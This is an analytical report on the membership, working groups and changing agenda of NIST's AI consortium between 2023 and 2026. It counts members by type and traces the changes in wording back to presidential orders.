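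### What is public about the terms of 2026

There seems to be no public copy of the agreement that new members sign in 2026, or of the amendment for existing members. NIST offers the template to "qualifying applicants", but it used the same phrase in November 2023 and that year's template is public, so the phrase does not show that NIST intends to keep the new one secret. Publication would not be unusual, since NIST has posted the 14-page template for its consortium on food nutrition and safety.

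The current fee is also unclear. NIST mentions none on the application page. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the May notice for a general audience, says there is "no cost to join", but this could easily mean only that applying is free. The $1,000 fee may still be in force.

The terms on national security matter more. PolicyRisk reports that NIST may set up separate research groups for this work with eligible consortium members. NIST alone would decide who takes part, members would have to meet extra security requirements, and the rules for classified work would come after the launch. These terms might loosen article 4.6, but not necessarily, because national security research does not have to involve testing a particular model. For example, one of the six task groups works with IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, on making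 language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts.

If NIST sets up the separate groups, security rules could give firms a larger share of the seats in work on severe harms than they have in the consortium as a whole, even though NIST would choose every participant. Defence contractors and large developers often have staff with security clearances, while most advocacy groups and many university departments have few or none.

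## Who the members are: a count of the published list

Companies made up about 52 per cent of the consortium's first members, according to a count of the list NIST published in February 2024. Adding the trade associations and similar bodies that companies fund brings industry's share to about 58 per cent. The list has 225 entries in alphabetical order and does not mark which are companies and which are charities. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI systems, appears under both B and H, so there are 224 different names.

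There seems to be no published breakdown of the membership by type. At the launch, NIST's director spoke of representatives from "industry, academia, civil society and the government" (NIST, 2024). All four groups were present, but in very unequal numbers, with only three government bodies among the 224 members. In a commentary, *Will the AI Safety Institute and the Consortium Model*, OODA Loop reprinted the names and asked whether the consortium would spread control over AI or concentrate it at NIST and the Commerce Department.

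### The rules and the result

The count sorts members by what they are, not by what they work on.

- A company is any business run for profit, including law firms, accounting partnerships and one-person consultancies.
- An industry body is a non-profit organisation that companies mainly fund or govern, such as a trade association.
- Universities include colleges, medical schools, and institutes that belong to a university, such as Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.
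- Government bodies are federal and state agencies.
- Everything else is a non-profit or civil society group. This covers advocacy groups, think tanks, professional societies, research institutes and non-profit hospitals.

Each name on the list counts once, including five members that NIST marked as provisional. One of the five is the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. GitHub counts separately from Microsoft, which owns it, and two universities each count twice because two of their units joined separately. Merging these related entries would change each share by less than one percentage point.

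| Type of member | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 117 | 52.2% |
| Industry bodies | 14 | 6.3% |
| Universities | 38 | 17.0% |
| Non-profit and civil society groups | 52 | 23.2% |
| Government bodies | 3 | 1.3% |
| Total | 224 | 100% |

Someone else applying the same rules would probably classify a few members differently, since there is little public information about some of the smaller ones. Companies alone have a thin majority, and would fall just below half if six of the 117 turned out to be non-profits. Industry as a whole has a safer majority, which would take 19 such changes to remove.

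### Hard cases

Legal form is a poor guide to whether a member belongs to industry, as the Frontier Model Forum shows. It is a non-profit, but its member firms fund it through fees and their representatives make up its operating board (Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*). It belongs to the tax category that American trade associations use, although it says it does not lobby. Its current members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*). All six are also in the consortium individually, so together with the forum they account for seven entries. When the forum joined, it wrote of working with "fellow industry partners" (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*), which suggests that it sees itself as part of industry too.

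MLCommons, which builds AI benchmarks, is harder to classify. Its *Our Members* page puts the membership at more than 125, including academics and other researchers. Companies pay most of the published fees, though. *Get Involved* lists a fee of $90,000 a year for a company with 500 or more employees, plus a joining fee of the same size, in return for voting rights and the chance to chair working groups. A company with 10 to 499 employees pays a fifth of that. MLCommons counts here as an industry body, but one could reasonably call it a research organisation.

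The same doubt applies to LF AI & Data, a branch of the Linux Foundation that hosts open-source software, and to the Coalition for Health AI, which brings hospitals and technology companies together.

Non-profit hospitals such as the Cleveland Clinic and Kaiser Permanente have no shareholders, but they buy a great deal of software, sell services and compete for patients. On questions about AI, they may want much the same things as a for-profit hospital chain.

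Standards bodies can also be classified as either industry or non-industry. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional society whose members are individual engineers, many of whom work for companies. BSI Group America, an arm of the British Standards Institution, sells certification, so it counts as a company even though its parent has no shareholders.

When it announced that it had joined the consortium, the Responsible AI Institute called itself a "member-driven non-profit" and offered its members conformity assessments and certifications. The members it named included Amazon Web Services and Boston Consulting Group. It counts as a non-profit here, but its interest in templates and standards is close to that of a company selling audits.

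| Change to the coding | Industry members | Industry share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 131 | 58.5% |
| Frontier Model Forum becomes a non-profit | 130 | 58.0% |
| MLCommons, LF AI & Data and the Coalition for Health AI become non-profits | 128 | 57.1% |
| BSI Group America becomes a non-profit | 130 | 58.0% |
| The Cleveland Clinic and Kaiser Permanente become companies | 133 | 59.4% |
| IEEE, the Responsible AI Institute, Partnership on AI and StateRAMP become industry bodies | 135 | 60.3% |
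| All the changes that lower the share | 126 | 56.3% |
| All the changes that raise the share | 137 | 61.2% |

Partnership on AI is a charity that large technology companies founded, and StateRAMP checks the security of cloud services that companies sell to state governments. Even with all these changes, the industry share stays between 56 and 61 per cent. Industry therefore makes up a majority of the consortium, but not an overwhelming one, since about four members in ten came from outside industry.

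### What kinds of company

A small minority of the companies train the most capable models. In the table, the frontier developers are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Adding Cohere and Inflection AI, which also trained large general-purpose models, would raise the figure to eight.

| Type of company | Number | Share of companies | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other software, data and hardware firms | 54 | 46% | Adobe, Apple, IBM, NVIDIA |
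| Consultancies and law firms | 20 | 17% | Accenture, Deloitte, DLA Piper |
| Assurance firms | 11 | 9% | BABL AI, Credo AI, Trustible |
| Banks, payment and investment firms | 10 | 9% | JPMorgan Chase, Vanguard, Visa |
| Defence and government contractors | 9 | 8% | Northrop Grumman, Palantir |
| Firms in other sectors | 7 | 6% | BP, Deere, Pfizer |
| Frontier developers | 6 | 5% | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |

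These categories are rougher than the split between companies and non-profits. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that does much of its work for the armed forces, counts here as a contractor. The four largest accounting networks (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) count as consultancies, but they also sell AI audits and compliance advice. Counting them as assurance firms instead would bring that category to 15.

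### Why assurance firms and banks care more about conformity work

If a hospital asks an assurance firm whether its diagnostic software is trustworthy, the firm has to choose criteria, defend them and persuade the hospital's lawyers that they are meaningful. With a NIST template, the firm can check the software against a document that carries a government laboratory's name, then sell the same check to the next hospital at lower cost. Conformity work can therefore create or enlarge such a firm's market.

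Some members were open about their commercial interest. MeriTalk's *White House Launches First Ever AI Safety Consortium* quotes the chief executive of stackArmor, which helps technology suppliers meet federal security requirements, as saying it was of the utmost importance to "offer proven solutions to the federal government". That is not improper, and federal agencies probably needed the help. But a company that wants to sell proven solutions has more use for a settled checklist than for a research project that might take years and fail.

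A bank's interest comes from buying AI. Its supervisors expect it to show that it has checked the models it relies on, including those built by others. Suppose a bank uses 40 AI products, and its staff spend 50 hours on each because every supplier documents its product differently. A common template that saved 10 hours per product would save 400 hours. It would also help the bank explain to a supervisor why it had trusted a particular supplier. By contrast, a test of whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent would give the bank almost no information about whether to use that model for mortgage applications.

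Frontier developers also benefit from common templates, since they answer questions from thousands of customers. But a large developer can publish its own documentation and expect most customers to accept it, and the savings from a common template are small compared with the cost of training a model. Its larger worries include what governments will require before it can release its next model, so it has a direct interest in tests of dangerous capabilities, whether it wants them to be strict, easy or absent.

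Assurance firms could sell those tests too, and some companies do, but the tests have few potential customers. In 2024, perhaps ten companies in the United States trained models worth testing for their ability to help with biological weapons, while thousands of organisations might pay to have their use of AI documented. A firm with one spare engineer would usually assign that engineer to the larger market.

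So if members influence the consortium towards conformity work, that influence most likely comes from the software suppliers, consultancies, auditors and banks in the broad middle of the list, rather than from the half-dozen developers that get most of the public attention.

### Members whose main concern is severe risk

Eight of the non-profit members in February 2024 worked mainly on severe risks from AI or on testing for them:

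- METR, which tests how well models can carry out long tasks on their own;
- Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers;
- Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of a model that might be working against its users;
- SecureBio, which works on preventing engineered pandemics;
- FAR AI, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for the Governance of AI and SaferAI, which do research or policy work on risks from advanced AI.

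They made up 3.6 per cent of the members. The count rises to 11, or about 5 per cent, if it includes the Frontier Model Forum and two companies: the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and Gladstone AI, which has advised the US government on catastrophic risks. RAND and the Federation of American Scientists also had relevant experts, but most of their work is on other subjects. The frontier developers employ many of the people who know how to run such tests.

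Small groups tend to write the drafts, so eleven organisations could do a lot. Together, METR, SecureBio and Gryphon Scientific could have designed a respectable set of tests. But most of the eight non-profits were small and depended on donations, so they had little time to spare.

### Who was missing

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the most obvious developer missing from the inaugural list. Crouse (2024) noted in *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, was also absent. The list included no federal agency with a security role and no Chinese developer, although NIST accepts foreign organisations.

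These absences are hard to interpret. An organisation may not have applied, may have applied too late, or may have been waiting for its lawyers to approve the agreement. The list also seems to have been incomplete. It omits Holistic AI, an assurance firm that announced that NIST had selected it as an inaugural member. It also omits an information and intelligence group at the University of Illinois, which announced its participation using the text of the launch release, in Newswise's *Information and Intelligence Group Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium*. Both are now members, as are the Future of Life Institute and xAI (under the name SpaceXAI).

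### How the membership had changed by October 2026

The list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026 has 190 entries. Three universities appear under two names each, which leaves 187 members.

| Type of member | February 2024 | October 2026 | 2024 members no longer listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 117 (52.2%) | 97 (51.9%) | 52 |
| Industry bodies | 14 (6.3%) | 14 (7.5%) | 1 |
| Universities | 38 (17.0%) | 41 (21.9%) | 8 |
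| Non-profit and civil society groups | 52 (23.2%) | 33 (17.6%) | 26 |
| Government bodies | 3 (1.3%) | 2 (1.1%) | 2 |
| Total | 224 | 187 | 89 |

Industry's share of the list has hardly changed, rising from 58.5 to 59.4 per cent, although about 40 per cent of the original names have gone and some 55 new ones have appeared. A growing industry majority therefore doesn't explain any large change in the consortium's work over the same period.

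The balance did shift among members outside industry. Half of the original non-profits are missing, compared with about a fifth of the universities. The missing groups include several that would have spoken for people affected by AI, such as the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, UnidosUS and the Leadership Conference's civil rights centre. The National Fair Housing Alliance and the Center for Democracy and Technology remain, and Black in AI and the World Privacy Forum have joined.

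The 2026 agreement may be one reason, because it limits what members may say in public about the consortium. Advocacy groups exist largely to speak in public, so they have more reason than university laboratories to refuse it. But 44 per cent of the original companies are missing too, and few of them would mind the rule as much. Many organisations may have lost interest during a year and a half with little activity. A few are probably missing because they were bought, Gryphon Scientific by Deloitte and the testing company Robust Intelligence by Cisco.

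Some of the missing members may also return. BABL AI remained actively involved, according to a February 2026 note on *BABL AI Lauds Launch of US AI Safety Institute Consortium* (Werner, 2024), but it was not on the list eight months later. This fits the theory that NIST now lists only members that have signed the amended agreement, which BABL AI could still do.

The mix of companies has changed more than their number. Five of the ten banks, payment and investment firms have gone: Bank of America, U.S. Bank, Visa, Wells Fargo and Wintrust. This reduces the financial industry's direct representation, though the Bank Policy Institute and three other financial industry bodies are still members and can make many of the same requests. Six of the eleven assurance firms have also gone, but Holistic AI, Intertek, LatticeFlow and Modulos, which sell similar services, have joined. Boeing, Lockheed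 Martin, RTX and the information technology arm of General Dynamics have joined Northrop Grumman, which was the only large weapons manufacturer among the members in 2024.

Members concerned with severe risk were more likely than most to stay. Seven of the eight non-profits in this group remain. SecureBio left, which is a serious loss because few other members specialised in biological risks. The Future of Life Institute and the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience have joined, bringing the total to nine, or 4.8 per cent of a smaller consortium. Two companies whose business is testing models have also joined. Gray Swan looks for ways to break models' safeguards, and Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) studies models' hacking abilities. With numbers this small, one or two members joining or leaving could reverse the trend, but these organisations did not leave in large numbers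 when NIST took "safety" out of the consortium's name.

### How NIST chose the members

NIST received more than 600 letters of interest for the first round and admitted 224 members. It has not published the names of those it declined, so outsiders cannot tell whether it favoured companies. If 450 of 600 applicants were companies, NIST would have admitted 26 per cent of the companies and 71 per cent of everyone else, a strong tilt away from industry. If only 250 were companies, the rates would be 47 and 31 per cent, a tilt towards industry.

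A first-come, first-served rule favours organisations that hear about a call early. The notice appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and the round closed about ten weeks later. Large companies and trade associations pay people to read the journal. A tenants' group or a patients' charity might have learned of the call from a newspaper after the launch, too late to apply.

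The application was not much of an obstacle. In the notice, NIST asked for contact details and answers to three questions, and it now estimates on its application page that the form takes about five minutes. The harder part for a small organisation is having something to offer.

Applicants had to contribute expertise, products, data or models, and NIST planned to start work once it had enough letters to cover "all the necessary components and capabilities". It was gathering resources for research rather than a cross-section of the people AI affects. A company with a product, a data set and a meeting room could offer something in nearly every category. An advocacy group could qualify on expertise alone, and the 2023 list of useful expertise included areas that suited such groups, such as fairness, responsible AI, and socio-technical methods, which study how a system works among the people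 who use it.

The October 2026 page no longer lists those three fields, or red-teaming, human-AI teaming, trustworthy AI and AI safety. NIST has added security vulnerabilities, leaving 11 fields where there were 17. Existing members do not have to reapply, so the change cannot have removed any of them directly. But a civil rights group considering joining today would find fewer fields that match its expertise, while an assurance firm would still find testing, governance and documentation. Over time, this could leave the consortium more inclined towards conformity work, though any such effect would have begun with NIST or the White House, not the members.

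### What a head count leaves out

Google and Erika Britt Consulting each have one entry, however many people they send to the consortium's meetings, if any. If every frontier developer sent ten people and every other member of the 2024 cohort sent one, the developers would make up under 3 per cent of the members but 22 per cent of the people attending. NIST has not published the participants' names, the hours they worked or the membership of steering committees. The count therefore shows that there are enough firms with a commercial stake to do most of the drafting, but it is little help in testing the prediction that they do.

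An organisation's type also does not determine what its representatives want. Google employs researchers who want better tests for dangerous capabilities, and staff who get products through customers' compliance reviews. Which of them attends could matter more than whether Google is a member. University laboratories sometimes depend on company grants, while the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, works mainly on the safety of the most capable models.

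The count does not measure access to models, which is the most unequally distributed resource. Only a developer can give others access to its unreleased models, and it can do so without joining the consortium because CAISI signs its testing agreements separately.

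## What the working groups were asked to do, and how that changed

Between December 2023 and May 2026, NIST replaced the consortium's five working groups with six task groups. The original group on dangerous capabilities had a very wide remit, but its replacement covers only chemistry and biology. NIST also stopped asking members for expertise in AI safety and fairness. Interoperability, however, was already an official aim before any organisation had joined. Judging by the dates, the White House probably caused most of the changes in wording, but it is much harder to tell who chose the six new subjects.

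### The five groups of 2023

In the template contract of December 2023, NIST offered members five working groups:

- Risk management for generative AI would apply NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to systems that produce text, images or sound.
- Synthetic content would look for ways to show where a picture or recording came from and whether AI had made it.
- Capability evaluations would produce guidance and benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm. Its remit covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running there without human help.
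- Red-teaming would write guidelines for deliberate attacks on AI systems.
- Safety and security would write guidance on managing "dual-use foundation models", the government's term for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security if someone misused them.

The capability group's remit was so broad that covering all of it would have required virologists, chemists, nuclear engineers and hackers, as well as people who know how to test language models.

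NIST had set the consortium nine tasks in its call for members a month earlier. Three of them do not fit any of the five groups: guidance on workforce skills, research on how people make sense of AI, and guidance on how the organisations behind an AI system depend on one another. Members may have worked on these subjects anyway, but no group was named after them. So the social side of the agenda had already lost some prominence before NIST announced any members.

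In the call for members, NIST described the project as serving the "priorities and taskings" of President Biden's executive order on AI. The 2023 list's focus on harmful capabilities was therefore partly presidential policy, not NIST's choice alone. This matters for any comparison with the 2026 list, because NIST was carrying out a president's instructions both times.

All five subjects were still in place in December 2024, when the members met in Maryland. NIST reported that the work on chemical and biological misuse had three parts: assessing what models can do, working out who might misuse them and how, and finding sound testing methods. It mentioned no presentations on cyber, nuclear or replication risks, but it was only giving examples, so some of that work may have been under way. Still, the work on dangerous capabilities that NIST described was already narrower than the remit six weeks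 before the change of president.

### The six groups of 2026

When it renamed the consortium on 29 May 2026, NIST announced these task groups:

- AI TEVV Zero Draft is to help people determine whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and a zero draft is an early text for a future standard.
- Annotation for AI Risks & Validity is to support a tool kit for ARIA, NIST's programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. Annotation usually means labelling a model's answers, for instance as harmful or harmless.
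- AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods is to identify gaps and open questions in the science of AI evaluation and decide which matter most.
- Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) is to work with IARPA, the intelligence research agency, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. The aim is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence.
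- AI Documentation Cards is to produce standard templates for describing data sets, models, systems and tests.
- Chemical and Biological Security is to share insights on new ways of measuring and evaluating AI that are relevant to those fields. NIST says it is restarting this group, so the work had evidently stopped at some point.

NIST has been inconsistent about how much of the old work will continue. In May it said the consortium would continue "some" of it, but two months later it told members that "much" of it would continue. NIST may also add to the six groups, since it expects the work to broaden.

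In 2023 NIST wanted the consortium to develop benchmarks for harmful capabilities. The new chemical and biological group has a more modest assignment, which is to share insights about measurement. It could do that by holding regular seminars. It might still build a test, but NIST has not promised one. None of the published descriptions mentions nuclear or radiological risks, autonomous replication, or models' hacking abilities.

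### What kind of work each group does

The table sorts the groups by their main purpose. Some could reasonably go elsewhere, so it also gives the most plausible alternative.

| Group | Main kind of work | Alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **2023** | | |
| Risk management for generative AI | conformity | none |
| Synthetic content | interoperability | general measurement science |
| Capability evaluations | dangerous capabilities | none |
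| Red-teaming | general measurement science | dangerous capabilities |
| Safety and security | dangerous capabilities | conformity |
| **2026** | | |
| TEVV zero draft | conformity | general measurement science |
| Annotation | general measurement science | none |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | general measurement science | none |
| BENGAL | government use | general measurement science |
| Documentation cards | interoperability | conformity |
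| Chemical and biological security | dangerous capabilities | none |

Synthetic content counts as an interoperability problem because a "made with AI" label is of little use unless other companies' software can read it. Detecting unlabeled fakes is a different problem, closer to measurement science.

Red-teaming has many uses. A tester might try to make a shop's chatbot hand out discounts, or make a powerful model explain how to spread a toxin. In the 2023 notice, NIST paired red-teaming with methods for protecting privacy, so it probably was not thinking only of the worst dangers.

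The safety and security group is the hardest to classify. In December 2024 its members presented work on safeguards for models that companies offer as an online service. The work dealt more with defences than capabilities, but its purpose was to prevent severe misuse. A developer could also have used the group's guidance to show that it had taken reasonable care, which would make the guidance conformity work.

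The zero draft group works on checking a system against requirements, which is close to the definition of conformity. The group's effect depends largely on how far it examines which tests are reliable. Documentation cards could also serve conformity, since a buyer might refuse any product without one. But a card might record that a developer trained a model only on English medical notes without indicating whether that is acceptable. The cards' first effect is to put the same facts in the same place for every product.

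BENGAL's problems also arise outside intelligence work. A bank, for example, also wants a model that reasons well and does not reveal confidential information. The group counts as government use because NIST names an intelligence agency as the partner and intelligence analysis as the goal.

On this count, two of the five groups in 2023 worked mainly on interoperability or conformity, compared with two of the six in 2026. Selective use of the alternative classifications could turn this into a rise from one of five to two of six, or a fall from three of five to one of six. The titles therefore do not show a clear move towards formats and compliance. The growth was in general measurement science and government use.

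Dangerous-capability work fell from between one and three of the five groups in 2023, depending on the classification, to one of six in 2026, with a narrower remit. This count ignores the size of each group, so the table would look the same if 100 people worked on documentation cards and ten on chemical and biological security.

### "Proven, scalable, and interoperable"

In the notice of 2 November 2023, before the consortium had members, NIST said that the consortium would help identify "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics". The phrase has appeared in the main official texts ever since, with small variations, but the stated purpose of the techniques and metrics has changed.

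| Date | Text | What the techniques are meant to promote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | call for members | "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" |
| July 2025 | White House AI Action Plan | "the development of AI" |
| May 2026 | notice renaming the consortium | "the development and use of AI" |
| July 2026 | statement that members may make | "innovative and secure development and use of AI" |
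| October 2026 | application page | "the development of super intelligence" |

The word "interoperable" predates the members, so its appearance in the 2026 notice is not a sign of their growing influence.

In 2023, NIST was interested in safe and trustworthy AI "particularly for the most advanced AI systems". It also cut this qualification from the later versions, which is a loss for work on dangerous capabilities because the most advanced systems are the most likely to have them.

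Someone apparently edited another sentence in a similar way, deleting what no longer suited. In 2023 NIST gave four reasons for expanding its work on AI measurement: to manage AI's risks, to help protect the public and the planet, to reduce uncertainty in the market, and to encourage innovation. In May 2026 its deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, used nearly the same sentence in NIST's announcement, but gave only innovation as a reason. Under Biden, NIST was already concerned with the market and with the "evolution of industry standards", which the first of the nine tasks mentioned.

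### The expertise that NIST asks for

NIST listed 17 fields of expertise in 2023, and the application page that NIST updated on 20 October 2026 has 11.

| Change | Fields |
| --- | --- |
| Kept (10) | data and data documentation; metrology; governance; system design and development; system deployment; testing, evaluation, validation and verification; explainability and interpretability; workforce skills; psychometrics; economic analysis |
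| Dropped (7) | AI safety; trustworthy AI; responsible AI; AI fairness; AI red-teaming; human-AI teaming and interaction; socio-technical methodologies |
| Added (1) | security vulnerabilities |

Four of the dropped fields name values. Dropping them may not exclude many people, because someone who tests models for dangerous abilities can still apply under testing and evaluation. The other three are kinds of research, and their loss could matter more. Human-AI teaming, for instance, includes studying whether a doctor using a diagnostic system makes better decisions than the doctor or the system would alone, which none of the remaining fields clearly covers.

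The new field replaces only part of red-teaming. A model has a security vulnerability if an attacker can trick it into revealing a company's files. A security engineer might not use that term for a model that tells anyone who asks how to make a poison, though the danger may be greater.

On the October page, NIST also replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in the list of fields and the statement of aims, but kept "AI" in the consortium's name and the application form. The President's order gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, as Giella reported. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, presumably including ordinary spam filters, so the new wording does not restore the earlier emphasis on the most advanced systems.

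### Who made each change, and when

| Date | Change | Author |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 November 2023 | nine tasks and 17 fields of expertise | NIST, under Biden's order |
| December 2023 | five working groups | NIST |
| early March 2025 | safety, responsible AI and fairness removed from members' agreements | NIST, after an order by Trump |
| June 2025 | AI Safety Institute renamed CAISI | Trump administration |
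| 23 July 2025 | recommendation to convene the "NIST AI Consortium" | White House |
| 29 May 2026 | new name, revised scope and six task groups | NIST, citing the White House plan |
| 29 September 2026 | "super intelligence" replaces "artificial intelligence" across government | President Trump |
| by 20 October 2026 | application page uses the new term | NIST |

#### The amendment of March 2025

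Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on returning to office and signed a new one, Executive Order 14179, on 23 January 2025. It called for a review of existing AI policies to find and remove obstacles to innovation. About six weeks later NIST sent the consortium's members an amended agreement, which Wired reported the same month. According to *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update, NIST had told its partners to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The earlier agreement had encouraged work on discrimination by AI systems, for example on the basis of race, sex or age.

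This accounts for three of the seven fields missing in October 2026. NIST could have dropped the other four at any point between the two lists. It created the application page in December 2025, so it may have settled most of the new list by then, five months before it announced the renaming.

NIST replaced only some of the earlier wording. On the consortium's question-and-answer page, updated in June 2025, it promised "effective and reliable" AI systems, where the 2023 notice had spoken of safe and trustworthy ones. But the page still described a measurement science for "trustworthy and responsible AI". NIST seems to have edited its texts piecemeal to satisfy a political instruction, without rethinking the whole programme.

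Political pressure also came from outside industry. On 7 March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, asked NIST for all messages between the institute's staff and consortium members that contained certain words, the first of which was "misinformation". The request came too late to have caused the amendment, but it shows that conservatives were already suspicious of the consortium for reasons unrelated to what companies wanted. A month later, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that Trump's campaign against "ideological bias" in AI had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners.

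#### The institute's new name

The institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, after months of doubt about whether it would survive. Fortune (2025) had noted in February that gutting it would fit the administration's emphasis on innovation but seem at odds with the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's AI work at a Senate hearing. Keeping the institute under another name may have been a way to satisfy both sides.

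Britain had made a similar change in February when, according to Fortune, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer work on social issues such as bias and disinformation. A critic writing in Tech Policy Press saw a shift towards national security in both countries, and thought it affected research agendas as well as governance. Members of an American consortium are unlikely to have caused the British renaming. The similarity suggests that wider politics contributed to both changes, although the same companies lobby both governments.

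#### The AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 mentions the consortium in one sentence, which recommends that the Commerce Department convene the "NIST AI Consortium". The sentence appears under the heading "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem" in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the plan in a database of AI policies. NIST formally adopted the new name ten months later.

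In its May 2026 notice, NIST wrote that the plan had "mandated" the consortium's new purpose. The plan listed it only as a recommended action, but NIST's wording leaves little doubt about the official reason for the change. FedScoop also attributed the new name and scope to the plan.

The rest of the White House's sentence is nearly identical to NIST's 2023 description of the consortium, but omits the words about safety and responsibility. Either the White House copied it from the notice, or someone at NIST supplied it, in which case NIST would have helped write the instruction it later cited. Agencies often do this, which makes it harder to separate the President's wishes from NIST's.

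The plan did not specify the six task groups, and this passage of it does not mention zero drafts, annotation or documentation cards. NIST borrowed some of the plan's headings for its May announcement, in which it promised an "AI evaluation ecosystem" and investment in "AI-enabled science", but none of the six groups is obviously about using AI to do science. The one new field of expertise may also come from the plan, because the White House wanted universities to help test AI systems for "security vulnerabilities", among other qualities.

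NIST departed from the plan's language on one subject. The White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation from the AI Risk Management Framework, as AGORA's copy shows. Ten months later, NIST announced a task group with "bias" in its name and misinformation among the problems it would address. In an intelligence agency, these words may refer mainly to a model that gives analysts false or slanted answers, which no administration would want. Still, the task group suggests that officials could keep a sensitive subject if it served a purpose the White House supported.

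#### The change to "super intelligence"

Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September. NIST's main page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the next day. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, posted a notice on its own page, *Super Intelligence*, saying that it was updating its language to comply.

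There is almost no doubt that NIST changed its vocabulary because the president insisted. The episode shows that NIST can make such a change quickly and that the change need not affect the work much. Ten of the eleven fields on the October page were also on the 2023 list, under the older term.

### Members, presidents or habit?

Presidential policy explains the deletions best. NIST removed safety and fairness from the agreement six weeks after an order that favored such a change, while the membership stayed at about 290. The idea also predated any visible opposition to those subjects from consortium members. In their 2024 platform, quoted by The National, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order because it imposed "radical left-wing ideas" on AI.

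Many members also had commercial reasons to keep fairness on the list. American banks must obey laws against discrimination in lending, and some assurance firms sell audits for bias. A method backed by NIST would have been useful to both. Biometric Update described a technology sector worried about cuts to the institute, which suggests that the industry had not just got what it wanted. Some firms may have been glad to see fairness go, but they had little reason to say so publicly.

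As a measurement agency, NIST has long favored common methods, which explains much of what survived. In an August 2019 plan for AI standards, NIST (2019) named nine areas of focus, including terminology, metrics, risk management, and methods for testing performance and reporting the results. The zero draft, the evaluation methods and the documentation cards would all have fitted easily into that plan. Five years later, in a description of its work under Biden, NIST hoped that shared evaluation exercises would advance "interoperable testing methodologies and testbeds".

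But habit does not explain the deletions, because safety and trustworthiness were also among the nine areas in 2019, during Trump's first term. NIST staff had been comfortable with both words under presidents of both parties, so somebody else probably wanted them removed.

NIST's habits may themselves partly reflect industry influence. It prepared the 2019 plan with advice from companies as well as the public, and had been listening to firms for decades before that. If firms had persuaded it long ago that common formats were important, the consortium's members would have had no need to ask again. Comparing 2023 with 2026 cannot detect such influence, because it would have been present at both dates.

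The dates are least helpful for the ten months between the Action Plan and the announcement of the task groups, when someone decided to create a group for documentation cards but not for synthetic content. NIST staff may have picked the projects they knew best, members may have told the Consortium Manager what they were willing to work on, or a White House official may have gone through the list. All three could have happened, and the public record would look the same in each case.

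Industry's share of the membership stayed close to 60 per cent, but that does not rule out an effect of membership. While Biden's order was in force, NIST had to work on dangerous capabilities whatever its members preferred. After Trump revoked it, NIST had more freedom to choose, and the same members with the same preferences could have had more influence. In that case, the revocation would have caused the agenda to change, and members would have influenced what it became. The timing of the orders cannot show whether this happened or NIST simply returned to its old interests. Records of who proposed each task group could help show which is right, as could members' comments on drafts of the 2026 agreement, but NIST has published neither.

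The chemical and biological group is hard to explain if firms simply steer the consortium towards compliance work. It is the only group that NIST describes as a restart, and it studies one of the dangers that the theory expects volunteers to neglect. NIST may have brought it back because the White House had included biosecurity in the Action Plan. The government was also paying for such work elsewhere while the consortium was quiet, and in August 2025 NIST awarded a contract titled *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). So the theory may be right that tests of this kind need public money or political backing, even though the White House, rather than the members, seems to have caused most of the visible changes.

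## What the consortium has produced

No public document seems to list the consortium as its author. Members presented three pieces of work in December 2024, at least two of which seem never to have been published. NIST has released nine documents on related subjects under its own name, but credits the consortium with advice on only two. Across these twelve items, work on dangerous capabilities stops in January 2025 and is replaced more by general measurement science than by compliance work.

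### What members presented in December 2024

NIST described each of the three pieces of work in one sentence, without giving titles or report numbers. Members who had worked on risk reporting presented findings on how organisations could share their risk data and analysis through a voluntary template. For example, a company that uses a chatbot to handle insurance claims might report which risks it had looked for, what it had found and what it had changed. Neither the template nor the findings seem to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company would have had to report test results or could have just described its procedures.

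The chemical and biological work had produced "key takeaways", which also seem to be unpublished. A takeaway might be that multiple-choice questions are a poor guide to what a model could help someone do in a laboratory, which would be useful for designing a test but is not a test itself.

Members also assessed how hard it is to prevent misuse of models that companies offer as an online service, and what to do next. It is unclear whether this work came out later, perhaps under another title.

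NIST cited the three presentations as examples of "several key developments", so there may have been others. Staff from two NIST units, the AI Safety Institute and the AI Innovation Lab, had worked closely with members during the year, so the presentations may not have been entirely the members' own work.

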